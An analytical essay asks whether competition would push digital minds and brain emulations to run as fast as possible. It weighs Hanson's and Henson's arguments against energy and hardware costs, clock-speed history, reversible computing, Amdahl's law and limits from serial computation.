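# Does competition push digital minds to run as fast as possible?

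## The claim that competition favours the fastest minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It can be an artificial intelligence of any design, conscious or not, as long as it can act on its own account and compete with others for work, money or influence. An emulation, or em, is a digital mind that copies the structure of a particular human brain. Engineers would make one by scanning the brain, recording its cells and their connections, and building a computer model that processes signals in the same pattern. A good enough model would respond to the world much as the original person does, so an employer could talk to it and persuade it to take a job. Most of the detailed thinking about speed concerns emulations. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) applied standard economics and engineering to a society in which ems do nearly all the work.

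### What it means to run a mind faster

A digital mind's speed depends on its hardware, so its owner can choose how fast it thinks. The speedup factor, s, is the number of times faster than a human the mind runs. Subjective time is time counted in the mind's own steps of thought. At s = 1,000, a mind goes through about 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, and when a person pauses for one second in conversation, it waits almost 17 subjective minutes. In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the typical em near s = 1,000 and thinks ems could plausibly run at anything from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster.

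The human brain has a very large number of slow parts working at once, which makes it a good candidate for speeding up. Suppose a computer imitates a brain by giving each processor a thousand simulated cells to update in turn. With twice as many processors, each has five hundred cells, so every round of updating takes about half as long and the mind runs about twice as fast. This stops working once each processor has only one cell. The mind has then reached its serial latency, the least time that a chain of dependent steps takes however much hardware the owner adds, and only faster circuits can speed it up further.

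Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that chips complete cycles millions of times as often as human neurons fire. They infer that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. The range is wide partly because a chip's clock speed, the number of cycles it completes per second, differs from s, the mind's speed relative to a human brain. If a brain takes about 200 steps a second, a one-gigahertz chip completes five million cycles per step, and a program that needs 5,000 cycles to reproduce each step runs at s = 1,000. Writers who mention a mind's clock speed usually mean s.

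The claim that competition favours the fastest minds is about serial speed, which is how fast one mind gets through steps that must be done in order. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson named two big features of ems: they can copy themselves, and they can change their speed. A thousand copies at human speed and one mind at s = 1,000 both produce 1,000 years of thinking per calendar year, and over a wide range they would cost about the same. Copies suit work that can be divided, such as answering a thousand customers, while a single fast mind suits sequential work, such as a long proof or a design whose parts must all fit together. Some of the disruption that people expect from digital minds would arrive without faster minds. Shulman and Bostrom describe how copying alone could produce centuries' worth of population change in a fraction of a human lifetime.

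The argument from competition does not depend on whether felt duration matters morally, which philosophers dispute. Shulman and Bostrom measure well-being in subjective time, while Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, denies that felt duration counts in itself.

### Four premises

If owners can buy speed, rivalry may make them buy it. A mind with more than two years to prepare for tomorrow's meeting ought to out-argue one that has a night, and whoever keeps to a human pace ought to lose ground. Some writers draw a political lesson from this. They hold that no voluntary slowdown could last, a voluntary slowdown being an agreement or practice by which minds that could run faster do not, with no outside power forcing them. The reasoning needs four premises:

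1. Large speed-ups are affordable.
2. Speed wins contests.
3. The winnings buy a growing share of resources.
4. No party can safely hold back alone.

Any of these could fail while the others hold. Affordability depends on the speed premium, which is the extra a buyer pays per unit of thinking to get it done sooner. If doubling the speed doubles the hourly bill, there is no premium. If it multiplies the hourly bill by ten, most buyers will prefer to run more copies at the slower speed.

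The advantage of speed is clearest in contests where the prize depends on being faster than rivals, whatever the absolute speed. A race to file a patent comes close. Much of economic life looks different because it depends on processes that faster thinking doesn't speed up, such as concrete setting or wheat ripening.

The winnings must also buy more hardware or more minds. A mind that won arguments but gained only prestige would not change the distribution of resources. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, he expects ems to earn their energy, cooling and hardware through productive work, and especially successful teams to be copied whole.

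Even if every faction that slows down alone loses, a group of factions that could watch one another and punish cheats might manage to stay slow. Getting from the fourth premise to the political lesson therefore requires a further reason to think that such a group would break up.

The premises can also support two different conclusions, and people who argue about them do not always say which they mean. The weak conclusion is that competing digital minds would run faster than humans. The strong conclusion is that they would run at the maximum speed that physics and engineering permit. The weak conclusion requires only that, somewhere above s = 1, extra speed is worth its price to someone and rivals feel some pressure to match it. The strong conclusion requires every further increase to be worth buying, right up to the maximum, even where the premium is very steep. There is a wide range of speeds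 between the two, and one natural stopping place is what Hanson calls the top cheap speed, the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. The weak conclusion may be troubling enough for human bystanders, since a mind running at s = 1,000 does 250 years of thinking in three calendar months.

### Henson's Red Queen

Keith Henson, an engineer long involved in the movement for space settlement, made an early and unusually blunt case that competition would push digital minds to run as fast as possible. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson (2012) asked why uploaded people (people who have moved their minds into computers) would speed themselves up, and he began his answer with courtship. He argued that intelligence attracts mates, and that part of being smart is thinking fast, or at least faster than the person one hopes to impress. Once people can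 pay for faster thought, each has a reason to outpace the others, so everyone speeds up and no one keeps an advantage. Henson called this a "Red Queen" situation, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. He expected it to push speed "to the limit, whatever it is", which he put at a millionfold or possibly a hundred times more. He spent most of the essay on how signal delays would then shrink the size of a community.

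Courtship is probably the weakest part of this argument. A display that anyone can buy shows money more than wit, and Hanson, who thinks speed would be easy to buy, expects ems to show off with clever speech more than with fast speech. But the argument doesn't depend on courtship. Henson also quoted the technologist Kevin Slavin on high-frequency trading firms, which were moving into hollowed-out buildings in Lower Manhattan to be a few microseconds closer to the point where the internet's cables enter the city. Those firms wanted a lead over other firms, so the microseconds would have been of little use to any of them if every firm had gained them at once.

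Henson estimated the electricity that million-fold minds would draw and the water needed to cool them, and treated both as engineering problems to solve on the way to the maximum speed. He did not ask when a further increase in speed would stop being worth its cost. His millionfold figure came from comparing a brain's 200 ticks a second with a chip's 200 million cycles a second, as though one cycle could do the work of one tick.

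Hanson answered on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the speeds of ems (brain emulations) "should intersect supply and demand", so each em would run as fast as its tasks justify at the going price. He expected cost to rise in proportion to speed up to perhaps a million times human speed, then ever more steeply towards a ceiling at perhaps a billion times.

This is a serious objection to the strong conclusion, but it does not rule out a race for speed. Someone who buys speed to beat a rival counts their own gain and ignores the rival's loss. Supply and demand can therefore settle at a speed that every buyer would lower if the others did too. Hanson seems to accept something like this, since he lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of an em economy.

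### Upheavals within one human life

The speed of digital minds matters to humans too, because they would have to live in the same world. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of very tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider what would happen if wars, revolutions and expropriations continued at historically typical intervals, but on digital timescales. A person would then have to survive an implausibly large number of them in a normal lifespan. They conclude that human security requires an "ultra-stable peace" and equally durable social and economic protections.

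We can estimate roughly how demanding that is. During an 80-year human life, minds running at s = 1,000 go through 80,000 subjective years. If a great upheaval happens once per subjective century, the person lives through 800 of them. If one happens every 10,000 subjective years on average, the person can expect eight, and if they strike at random, the chance of living through none is about 1 in 3,000. For a person to have a 90% chance of avoiding them all, upheavals in digital society would have to be about 760,000 subjective years apart on average, which is longer than our species has existed.

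The calculation assumes that upheavals speed up as much as thought does, which is doubtful for many of them. Quarrels between factions and changes of doctrine might well speed up that much, but armies, harvests and factories would speed up much less. So 800 is surely too many. Still, the count would have to fall by a factor of more than seven thousand for that nine-in-ten chance, and the slowness of physical processes alone seems unlikely to reduce it that far.

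Hanson describes the same mismatch in chapter 27 of *The Age of Em*. Humans would experience only days while a typical em experienced years, so people would have little time to adapt. Most of the large changes in their lives, such as wars and shifts in wages, rents and interest rates, would come from outside human society. He hopes people could live as the retirees of the new world, on the property they owned at its start, and that ems would respect that property for much the same reasons that workers today do not rob pensioners. This arrangement would last only as long as the society upholding it. In the book's opening chapter, Hanson discusses both humans and the retired ems who run slowly to save money, and writes that "a collapse or big revolution could kill them". He also thinks the early em era might last only a year or two on the calendar, which would be several thousand years to the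 ems, before something stranger replaces it.

The human side of this has received too little attention. The economist Bryan Caplan complained in Econlib (2016) that only about 2 per cent of Hanson's book is about the lives of biological humans.

Bostrom and Shulman also worry that unregulated evolutionary dynamics would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favour of whatever is most "reproductively fit in the very short run". This kind of fitness does not depend on anyone wanting the outcome, and a short equation can describe it.

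### Selection by growth in resources

Competitive selection is the growth in share of those whose way of operating gains them resources faster, whether or not anyone intends it. The usual description is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)

Here xᵢ is the share of all resources that type i holds, gᵢ is the rate at which its resources grow, and ḡ is the average growth rate across all types, weighted by share. The types might be minds running at different speeds, or factions with different policies on speed. A type's share rises if its resources grow faster than the average and falls if they grow more slowly, even if they are still growing.

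In an example with two types, fast minds start with 1 per cent of resources and slow minds with the rest. The fast minds' resources grow faster by 5 percentage points a month, so the equation reduces to dx/dt = 0.05x(1 − x), where x is the fast minds' share and t is time in months. The ratio of the fast minds' resources to the slow minds', x/(1 − x), therefore grows in proportion to e^(0.05t). It starts at 1 to 99 and must reach 1 to 1 for the fast minds to hold half of all resources. This 99-fold increase takes ln 99 ÷ 0.05, or about 92 months.

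The fast minds reach only 10 per cent in the first four years, so an observer might not be alarmed. They pass half less than four years later and reach 99 per cent after another 92 months. The timing depends on the size of their advantage. At half a percentage point a month, they need 77 years to reach half. Growth that both types share does not affect the timing. Hanson expects an em economy to double roughly every month, while ours takes about 15 years, but with a 5-point gap the fast minds would take 92 months to reach half in either economy.

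The premise that no party can *safely* hold back is also ambiguous, because a party's resources can grow while its share of the total shrinks. Suppose the slow minds start with 99 per cent of all resources, and their resources grow at 1 per cent a month while the fast minds' grow at 6. By the equation, after 92 months the slow minds own two and a half times what they started with, but their share has dropped to half. They have lost nothing if they only wanted a comfortable life, but a great deal if they need to outbid the fast minds for land, outvote them or deter them from attacking. Hanson predicts that humans in the em era will likewise see their total wealth rise fast as their fraction of all wealth falls.

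Most importantly, the equation measures resources gained per calendar month and has no term for the amount of thinking done. A faction that raises its minds from s = 1 to s = 1,000 does a thousand times as much thinking per month, but its hardware bill rises by roughly the same factor. If it wins no more business than before, its growth rate falls, and selection works against it. If it instead replaces a thousand minds at human speed with one at s = 1,000, the amount of thinking stays the same and the bill stays roughly the same, so its growth rate changes only if the work is worth more when a single mind does it in sequence.

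Hanson lists faster ems among the "growth myths" he rejects. He thinks their speed should not much increase economic growth, and that the em economy grows quickly mainly because factories can make workers as fast as they make other capital. But even if speed left total growth unchanged, fast minds could use it to take business from slow ones.

The worked case also assumes that the size of the advantage is fixed, which it would not be in a real contest. If speed helps because it beats rivals, the advantage shrinks as the rivals speed up too. Once they all run at the same pace, their growth rates are equal again and their shares stop changing, but every party is now paying for faster hardware and any that slowed down would start to lose share. This is Henson's Red Queen in the terms of the equation, and it can happen at any speed where the next increase would still cover its cost.

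## How to price a speed-up: energy and hardware

A race for speed stops when the next increase no longer covers its cost. An owner can make a digital mind faster by spreading it over more processors or by raising the clock speed of its chips. More processors raise the total bill but leave the cost of each thought about the same, while a higher clock speed, past a certain point, makes each thought more expensive. An owner can price a given speedup by working out how much of it extra processors can supply, charging for that part in proportion, and charging for the rest at the rising rate for higher clock speeds.

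### Adding hardware

Doubling the processors doubles the hourly bill. It also doubles the thinking done in an hour if all the work can be split among them. If some steps have to wait for others, the gain from adding processors fades, as Amdahl's law describes.

If a humanlike mind needs 10¹⁶ operations for each subjective second and each operation takes 10⁻¹² joules, the mind draws 10⁴ joules a second at human speed, or 10 kilowatts, about as much as an electric shower. At s = 1,000 it draws 10 megawatts. At s = 1,000,000 it draws 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. With electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a subjective hour costs a dollar at all three speeds.

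The assumed energy per operation is close to what current hardware achieves. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second at a rated power of 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Chips rarely run at full capacity, and if this one does useful work only 40 per cent of the time while drawing full power throughout, the figure rises to 1.8 × 10⁻¹² joules.

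| Speedup factor | Assumed 10⁻¹² J per operation | H100, fully used | H100, 40% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kW | 7 kW | 18 kW |
| 1,000 | 10 MW | 7 MW | 18 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 10 GW | 7 GW | 18 GW |

The 10¹⁶ figure is the least certain number here, because estimates of how much computing a human brain does differ by factors of thousands. Every entry in the table scales in proportion to it. Electricity also costs less than hardware. Ten fully used H100s would run this mind at human speed, and if each rents for $2 an hour, a subjective hour costs $20 in hardware and about 70 cents in power.

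### How far proportional pricing goes

The cost of running a mind rises in proportion to its speed only up to the top cheap speed. In *Scales*, a passage of *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that speed from two comparisons between brains and electronics. The first is how fast signals travel. Nerve fibres carry them at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on a circuit board move at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If signal delay limits a mind's speed, and its hardware is no bigger than a brain, even the parts of the brain with the fastest nerves could run a million times faster.

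Hanson then asks how quickly a computer can work out whether a simulated neuron should fire. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest electronic circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, roughly ten billion times faster. If a parallel program needs 10,000 of these circuit cycles to reproduce one firing, the speed-up is ten billion divided by 10,000, which is again a million. Hanson thinks 10,000 cycles is plausible because quite complex parallel programs can run in that many cycles.

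Hanson adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make the fastest circuits profitable. If they are not, the top cheap speed could be much lower. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, give peak clock speeds of about 2 gigahertz for the H100 and the newer GB200. A 2-gigahertz chip completes 40 million cycles in 20 milliseconds, and at 10,000 cycles per firing that makes s = 4,000. So his method gives a figure 250 times smaller when it uses the clock speeds of chips that people buy. The 10,000 is also an example, not a measurement. At 1,000 cycles per firing the same chip would reach s = 40,000, and at a million cycles only s = 40.

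The two halves of the million-fold estimate are also hard to reconcile, because the comparison of signal speeds assumes brain-sized hardware, and a machine that gives off several gigawatts of heat could not be that small. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expect costs to be nearly linear at low speeds and to rise more steeply near the limits of technology, but they cite Hanson for the linear range, so their estimate is not independent of his.

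People often read a chip's clock speed as a mind's speed, as Henson did, without dividing by the number of cycles each step takes. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the brain's rate at about one kilohertz and the H100's at 1,755 megahertz, which suggests a speedup factor of about 1.8 million. But the chip has only about 564,000 multiply-accumulate units, circuits that each handle one connection of a neural network at a time. In a network with 175 billion connections, the size the essay uses for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each unit has to handle about 310,000 of them in turn. The chip can therefore make at most about 5,700 passes through the network each second, or fewer than six for each tick of the brain. No one knows whether one pass is comparable to one tick, but the correction is a factor of 310,000 either way.

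An estimate with this error is easy to recognise because it includes neither the size of the mind nor the number of processors. On the same hardware, a mind with twice as many connections should run at about half the speed, but a gigahertz comparison gives both minds the same s.

### Why very slow minds pay a premium

Proportional pricing also fails at the bottom of the range, because a mind takes up memory whether or not it is thinking. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains this with two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs about twice the computing power, but both need about the same amount of memory. If c is the cost of the computing for one subjective hour and m is the rent of the memory for one calendar hour, then

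cost of a subjective hour = c + m/s

The second term hardly matters at high speeds. When s falls to m/c, memory costs as much as computing, and a subjective hour costs twice what it does for a fast mind. At half that speed, it costs three times as much. Below that, slowing down further saves almost nothing per clock hour, so there is little reason to do it.

Hanson calls the speed at which the two costs are equal the base speed. In *The Ghosts Of Em* he reports estimates based on present-day costs, made with Grace's help, that range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, with a middle value of a ten-billionth. Grace calculates that a mind running at the middle value since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year by now. The base speed might be much higher for a mind that must stay in fast working memory between steps, because that memory costs far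 more than disk space.

Even so, human speed is at least a million times the base speed on these estimates, so memory would be a millionth of the bill or less. A faction that wants to live at a human pace therefore pays almost nothing extra per thought. Slowing a mind from s = 1,000 to s = 1 saves very nearly 99.9 per cent of its running cost.

### Raising the clock speed

Once extra processors stop helping, only faster circuits can make the mind faster. What they cost depends on how transistors switch. Each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance, and Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the energy lost in an ordinary chip as ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. Frequency does not appear in this expression. As Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, in *CPU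 DB*, point out, lowering a chip's frequency alone reduces its power but not its energy per operation. The saving comes from voltage. Circuits need a higher voltage to switch reliably at a higher frequency, and if the two rise in proportion, the energy per operation rises with the square of the frequency. That gives

cost per operation = h/f + kf²

Here f is the frequency, h is the rent of the hardware per second, scaled to a circuit that does one operation per cycle, and k is a constant that covers the price of energy and cooling. A higher frequency spreads the rent over more operations but makes each of them use more energy. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

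−h/f² + 2kf = 0, so f = (h/2k)^(1/3)

At this frequency h/f equals 2kf², so hardware makes up two thirds of the cost of each operation and energy one third. If energy costs 1 unit per operation, hardware costs 2. Doubling the frequency halves the hardware cost to 1 unit and quadruples the energy cost to 4, which raises the total from 3 units to 5, or by about 67 per cent. The mind also performs twice as many operations per hour, so its hourly bill is 3.3 times what it was.

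Small increases in speed are much cheaper, because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point. Running 10 per cent above the optimum adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of an operation, while running at ten times the optimum multiplies it by 33. In Henson's Red Queen race, a mind that only has to be slightly quicker than its rival can therefore get ahead for almost nothing, and the rival can catch up just as cheaply. The extra cost begins to restrain them only after many such rounds.

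Real chips follow the formula only roughly, and only over part of their range. *Modality Inflation* (2025) reports that raising a graphics chip's clock speed from 1,050 to 1,410 megahertz increased throughput by 13.4 per cent and energy per request by 24.9 per cent. If energy rose with the square of throughput, the increase would have been 29 per cent. Energy use can rise more steeply near the top of a chip's range. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which capping power cut energy use by 22 to 24 per cent and performance by only 5 to 8 per cent.

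Lowering a chip's clock speed saves energy only up to a point. *KAIROS* (2026) ran AI agents on a graphics chip and cut energy use by about 30 per cent, with little loss of performance, by lowering the clock speed from 1,680 to 900 megahertz. Below 900 megahertz, energy use rose sharply because requests arrived faster than the chip could serve them, its memory overflowed, and it had to redo work it had discarded. Sharma and colleagues saved up to 28 per cent by lowering clock speeds, but they also found that energy use rose again at low speeds, because slower work keeps waiting chips drawing power for longer.

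The formula also leaves out the difficulty of getting heat out of a chip. The H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and uses 7 cents of electricity an hour. Energy should cost half as much as hardware at the optimum, but here it costs about a thirtieth as much, so the owner ought to raise the frequency to about 2.4 times its current level. But power is energy per operation times operations per second, so it grows with the cube of the frequency, and the chip would give off 10 kilowatts instead of 700 watts. No ordinary cooling system removes that much heat from a single chip, and the transistors might not survive the voltage. When hardware is expensive and electricity is cheap, heat removal limits the frequency and can keep it below the level that would minimise cost. Any further increase then requires better cooling, the cost of which can jump suddenly.

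### The end of the clock-speed race

Computer makers reached this limit in the mid-2000s, in what is probably the best historical test of whether competition pushes speed to the maximum. For about two decades, Intel and its competitors had sold processors with ever higher clock speeds. Danowitz and colleagues, whose database covers 790 processors, found that frequency rose about 200-fold between Intel's 80386 and its Pentium 4.

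Shrinking transistors had long helped to offset the extra power that faster chips need. Under a 1974 rule called Dennard scaling, a chip of a given size uses the same power however many transistors engineers fit onto it. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) says the rule broke down around 2006. Transistors leak current and need a minimum voltage to switch, and neither the leakage nor the voltage falls in proportion to transistor size. Chips in the database were departing from the rule before then. Their power density, the power used per square millimetre of chip, rose more than 32-fold between the 80386 processor and 2005.

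The chip industry expected clock speeds to rise much further than they did. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade At The Ceiling* reports that forecasts from 2002 had processors reaching 30 gigahertz by 2010. De Gelas (2005), in *The Quest for More Processing Power, Part One*, wrote that Intel had hoped for 5 gigahertz from the Pentium 4 design and nearly 10 from its descendants. Intel reached 3.8 gigahertz, with a chip that gave off up to 115 watts of heat and wasted somewhere between 35 and 50 per cent of its power as leakage. In October 2004 the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor relayed reports that Intel had given up on a 4-gigahertz Pentium and would put two slower processors on one chip.

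Because power grows with the cube of frequency, two cores at 79 per cent of full speed use the same power as one core at full speed, but together do 59 per cent more work. A customer whose work can be split between two cores is therefore better off with the slower pair.

More than twenty years later, clock speeds have risen very little. PC Gamer's *New rumour claims with '100%' confidence that AMD's next-gen Zen 6 desktop* reported in June 2026 that the fastest PC processor yet sold reaches 6.2 gigahertz and AMD's fastest reaches 5.7. An enthusiast briefly ran one core of an Intel chip at 9.2 gigahertz, cooled with liquid helium, but heise online's *Record clock speed* describes the record as having no practical use.

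This counts against the strong conclusion. Intel and AMD were determined rivals, their customers wanted faster machines, and transistors kept getting quicker, yet clock speeds settled well below what chips can reach briefly. But the episode is limited evidence, because chip designers kept competing on speed after clock speeds stalled, making single programs run faster by getting more work out of each cycle. Most customers could also make do with a second core, which wouldn't help a mind whose task can't be divided. If the prize is large enough, that mind's owner may be willing to pay for helium cooling.

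### The Landauer limit and reversible chips

Future chips will use less energy per operation, but no chip that erases information can reduce it to zero. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, which *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* gives as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* notes that a computer with a trillion transistors, each switching a trillion times a second, would lose about 3 kilowatts this way.

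According to Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits*, present chips release a few thousand times the Landauer limit for each logical operation, and it would be hard to get even a very efficient silicon chip below a hundred times. If chips went from 3,000 times the limit to 100, and everything else on them improved equally, energy use would fall 30-fold. The million-fold mind on fully used H100s would then need about 233 megawatts instead of 7 gigawatts, which is still the output of a small power station.

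Going further means erasing less. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it has few bits to erase. Its circuits also have to switch gently, which engineers call adiabatic operation. An ordinary chip applies the full voltage at once and later dumps the charge to ground. An adiabatic chip raises the voltage along a ramp and then draws most of the charge back into the power supply. Łukowski and colleagues give its loss as 2RC/T times that of an ordinary chip, where R is the resistance of the switch, C the capacitance and T now the duration of the ramp. A ramp twice as long loses half as much energy. Energy per operation therefore rises in proportion to frequency instead of with its square:

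cost per operation = h/f + kf

*A Future Of Pipes* (Hanson 2013) works out from this formula that the cost per operation is lowest at f = √(h/k), where half the budget goes on hardware and half on energy and cooling. Hanson therefore forecasts that cooling pipes will fill about half the volume of future cities full of computers. Doubling the frequency from that optimum halves the hardware cost per operation and doubles the energy and cooling cost. If each starts at 1 unit, the total rises from 2 units to 2.5, an increase of 25 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for ordinary chips. At ten times the optimal frequency, an operation costs five times as much, compared with 33 times for ordinary chips.

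So reversible hardware makes the premium less steep, but it also gives owners a strong reason to run their circuits slowly. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British start-up Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use by a factor of four. Twice as many chips at half the speed then do the same work for half the power. This suits AI well because much of its computation runs in parallel (Quanta Magazine, 2025). It would suit an emulation for the same reason until each processor had only one cell to simulate, after which slowing the clock further would slow the mind.

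It is uncertain how soon any of this will become practical. Sandia National Laboratories (2023), a US government research centre, suggested that adiabatic switching could improve the raw efficiency of standard chip technology more than 100-fold. The gains from hardware so far have been much smaller. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that Vaire's first component tests suggested a 50 per cent cut in electricity use for many computations. Its test chip, Ice River, used about 30 per cent less energy in August 2025, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, described the company's chips in 2026 as a proof of concept, not a commercial product.

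Simulations have given better results than the test chip. Łukowski and colleagues simulated small adiabatic circuits in a modern manufacturing process and found savings of up to about five times, at reduced frequencies. They also found losses that longer ramps do not remove, including charge that gets trapped when the voltage falls too low to draw it back. Reversible designs also need extra circuitry to hold intermediate results and then undo them. Because this overhead can outweigh the energy recovered, *RENESIS* (2026) presents a design tool that compares the two for each circuit. For comparison, Hanson expects emulations on reversible hardware to use much less energy than a human brain at the same speed. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so on the assumptions used here, meeting that expectation would require energy per operation to fall more than 350-fold from the H100's level.

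In both formulas, when hardware gets cheaper and energy does not, h falls and the cheapest frequency falls with it. Hanson makes this point about reversible machines, where some of the gain from better manufacturing goes into running each gate more slowly. Suppose the rent of reversible hardware drops 100-fold. The cheapest frequency falls to a tenth of its old value, and so does the cost of an operation at that frequency. An operation at the old frequency still costs about half as much as before, because its energy cost has not changed. A mind that was paying the lowest price, already has one processor for every cell, and keeps its old speed will now pay about five times the new lowest price.

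## How to find the limits set by serial steps and distance

Some delays remain no matter how much an owner spends. A mind may have to wait for the result of an earlier step, for a machine to move or for a person to reply, and its messages cannot travel faster than light. In some kinds of work, these delays make most of a large speedup worthless.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described how little a job gains when only part of it goes faster. Let b be the share of the original time that stays slow, and let the rest go s times faster. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

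1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

However large s becomes, the overall speedup never exceeds 1/b. If 10 per cent of a task stays slow, speeding up the rest can't make the whole task more than ten times faster.

Suppose a task takes a person 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting for laboratory results. A mind at s = 1,000 does the thinking in a little over two hours, but the results still take ten days, which feel to the mind like 27 years. At s = 1,000,000 the thinking takes eight seconds, so the mind finishes only two hours sooner than it did at s = 1,000. The gain is smaller still when the part that speeds up is a small share of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI tools for chip design, works through a case in which one stage takes 20 per cent of the time and becomes 20 times faster. The whole job then goes 1.235 times faster, and even an infinitely fast tool would make it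 only 1.25 times faster.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. As the same paper points out, real projects have many strands, so a mind can often think about one while it waits for another. The time then depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the one before.

Waiting can also make thought more expensive. If the mind at s = 1,000 reserves its hardware for the full ten days, it uses that hardware less than 1 per cent of the time, and each useful hour of thought costs about 112 times what it would without the wait. At s = 1,000,000 the multiple is about 111,000. The owner can avoid most of this extra cost by pausing the mind, which then needs only memory, and renting out its processors, though the results still take ten days.

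### What stays slow for a fast mind

The most obvious limit is the time that physical experiments take. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate that future AI could speed up the cognitive tasks of biomedical research by up to 100 times and the physical ones by up to 25. With both speedups at their maximum, a project that had divided its time equally between the two would run 40 times faster. Laboratory work would then take up four fifths of the remaining time, so even infinitely fast thought would only make the project 50 times faster than it was originally. The eight senior researchers they interviewed doubted that experiments could speed up as much as estimated, though they found large gains plausible in writing and publishing papers.

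The slow share can be reduced, however, and rivals would work hard to reduce it. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays. Its developers thought better planning could cut that to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two. Another laboratory ran 16 chemical samples at a time and completed 688 experiments in eight days. Running experiments side by side helps only when the design of one doesn't depend on the result of another. Some experiments also have to wait for the process they study, such as aging in mice.

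Sandberg (2018) notes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that the response time of many physical systems grows in proportion to their size. A fast mind therefore needs small machines, and Hanson expects a body that feels natural at s = 1,000 to be about a millimetre tall. Such a body can assemble small parts but cannot carry a steel beam. A half-hour delivery across the city also takes three subjective weeks at that speed. Faster sensors do not fully solve the problem, because a camera that takes a thousand times as many pictures a second collects a thousandth of the light in each.

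*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a well-known example from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a mind at s = 10,000 watches a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. A one-metre fall would actually seem to take about 75 minutes, which is still very slow. In the same passage, such a mind writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. That is believable for a thesis in philosophy but not for one on ageing mice, because the mice would not age any faster.

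Fast minds also have to wait for slower people and software. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with each other. A lawyer who answers the next day keeps a client at s = 1,000 waiting for 2.7 subjective years. Ordinary software causes similar delays, and AI agents already have to wait for their tools. A calculation that takes an hour on the fastest available computer takes six subjective weeks at s = 1,000, and thinking faster does not make it finish sooner.

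### When copies cannot replace speed

Amdahl's law applies to extra copies as well as to faster minds. Copies are limited by the thinking that has to happen in order. Sandberg gives the example of adding up N numbers. One processor needs about N steps, but N processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, so a million numbers take only 20 rounds. Calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another can't be split up this way, because each position depends on the one before.

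Let T be the total number of steps in a task and C the number on its critical path. However many copies work on the task, they can't finish it in less time than C steps take. So a thousand minds at human speed can match one mind at s = 1,000 only if C is at most a thousandth of T.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact definition of parallel and inherently serial problems. It considers circuits of simple logic gates arranged in layers. All the gates in a layer work at once, but each layer needs the output of earlier ones, so the number of layers, or depth, measures how long the work must take. A problem with N inputs is parallel if some circuit solves it with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of N and a depth that grows no faster than a power of log N. Any other problem is inherently serial. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain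 of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also uses circuit depth to measure the minimum serial computation a problem needs when parallel work is plentiful.

In an easy Sudoku, a solver can fill many blanks independently, so a roomful of people could divide the work. Extra people don't help with a hard Sudoku, because each blank depends on others. Liu and colleagues argue that the same dependence arises in predicting the motion of many colliding particles, choosing a good sequence of actions, and answering mathematical questions that take several steps. The particle example matters for a mind that hopes to avoid slow experiments by simulating them, since the simulation may itself be a long chain of steps.

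The standard example is the circuit value problem: given a circuit and its inputs, find the output. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order. Computer scientists call the problem P-complete, which means it has a reasonably efficient solution and every other problem with one can be translated into it. A very fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would therefore give one for all of them. According to *Strongly Polynomial Parallel Maximum Flow Revisited* (2026), no one knows a method for circuit value problems whose depth grows substantially more slowly than the size of the circuit. The list of P-complete problems is long, and *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (October 2026) added a problem about a grid whose cells follow a simple majority rule.

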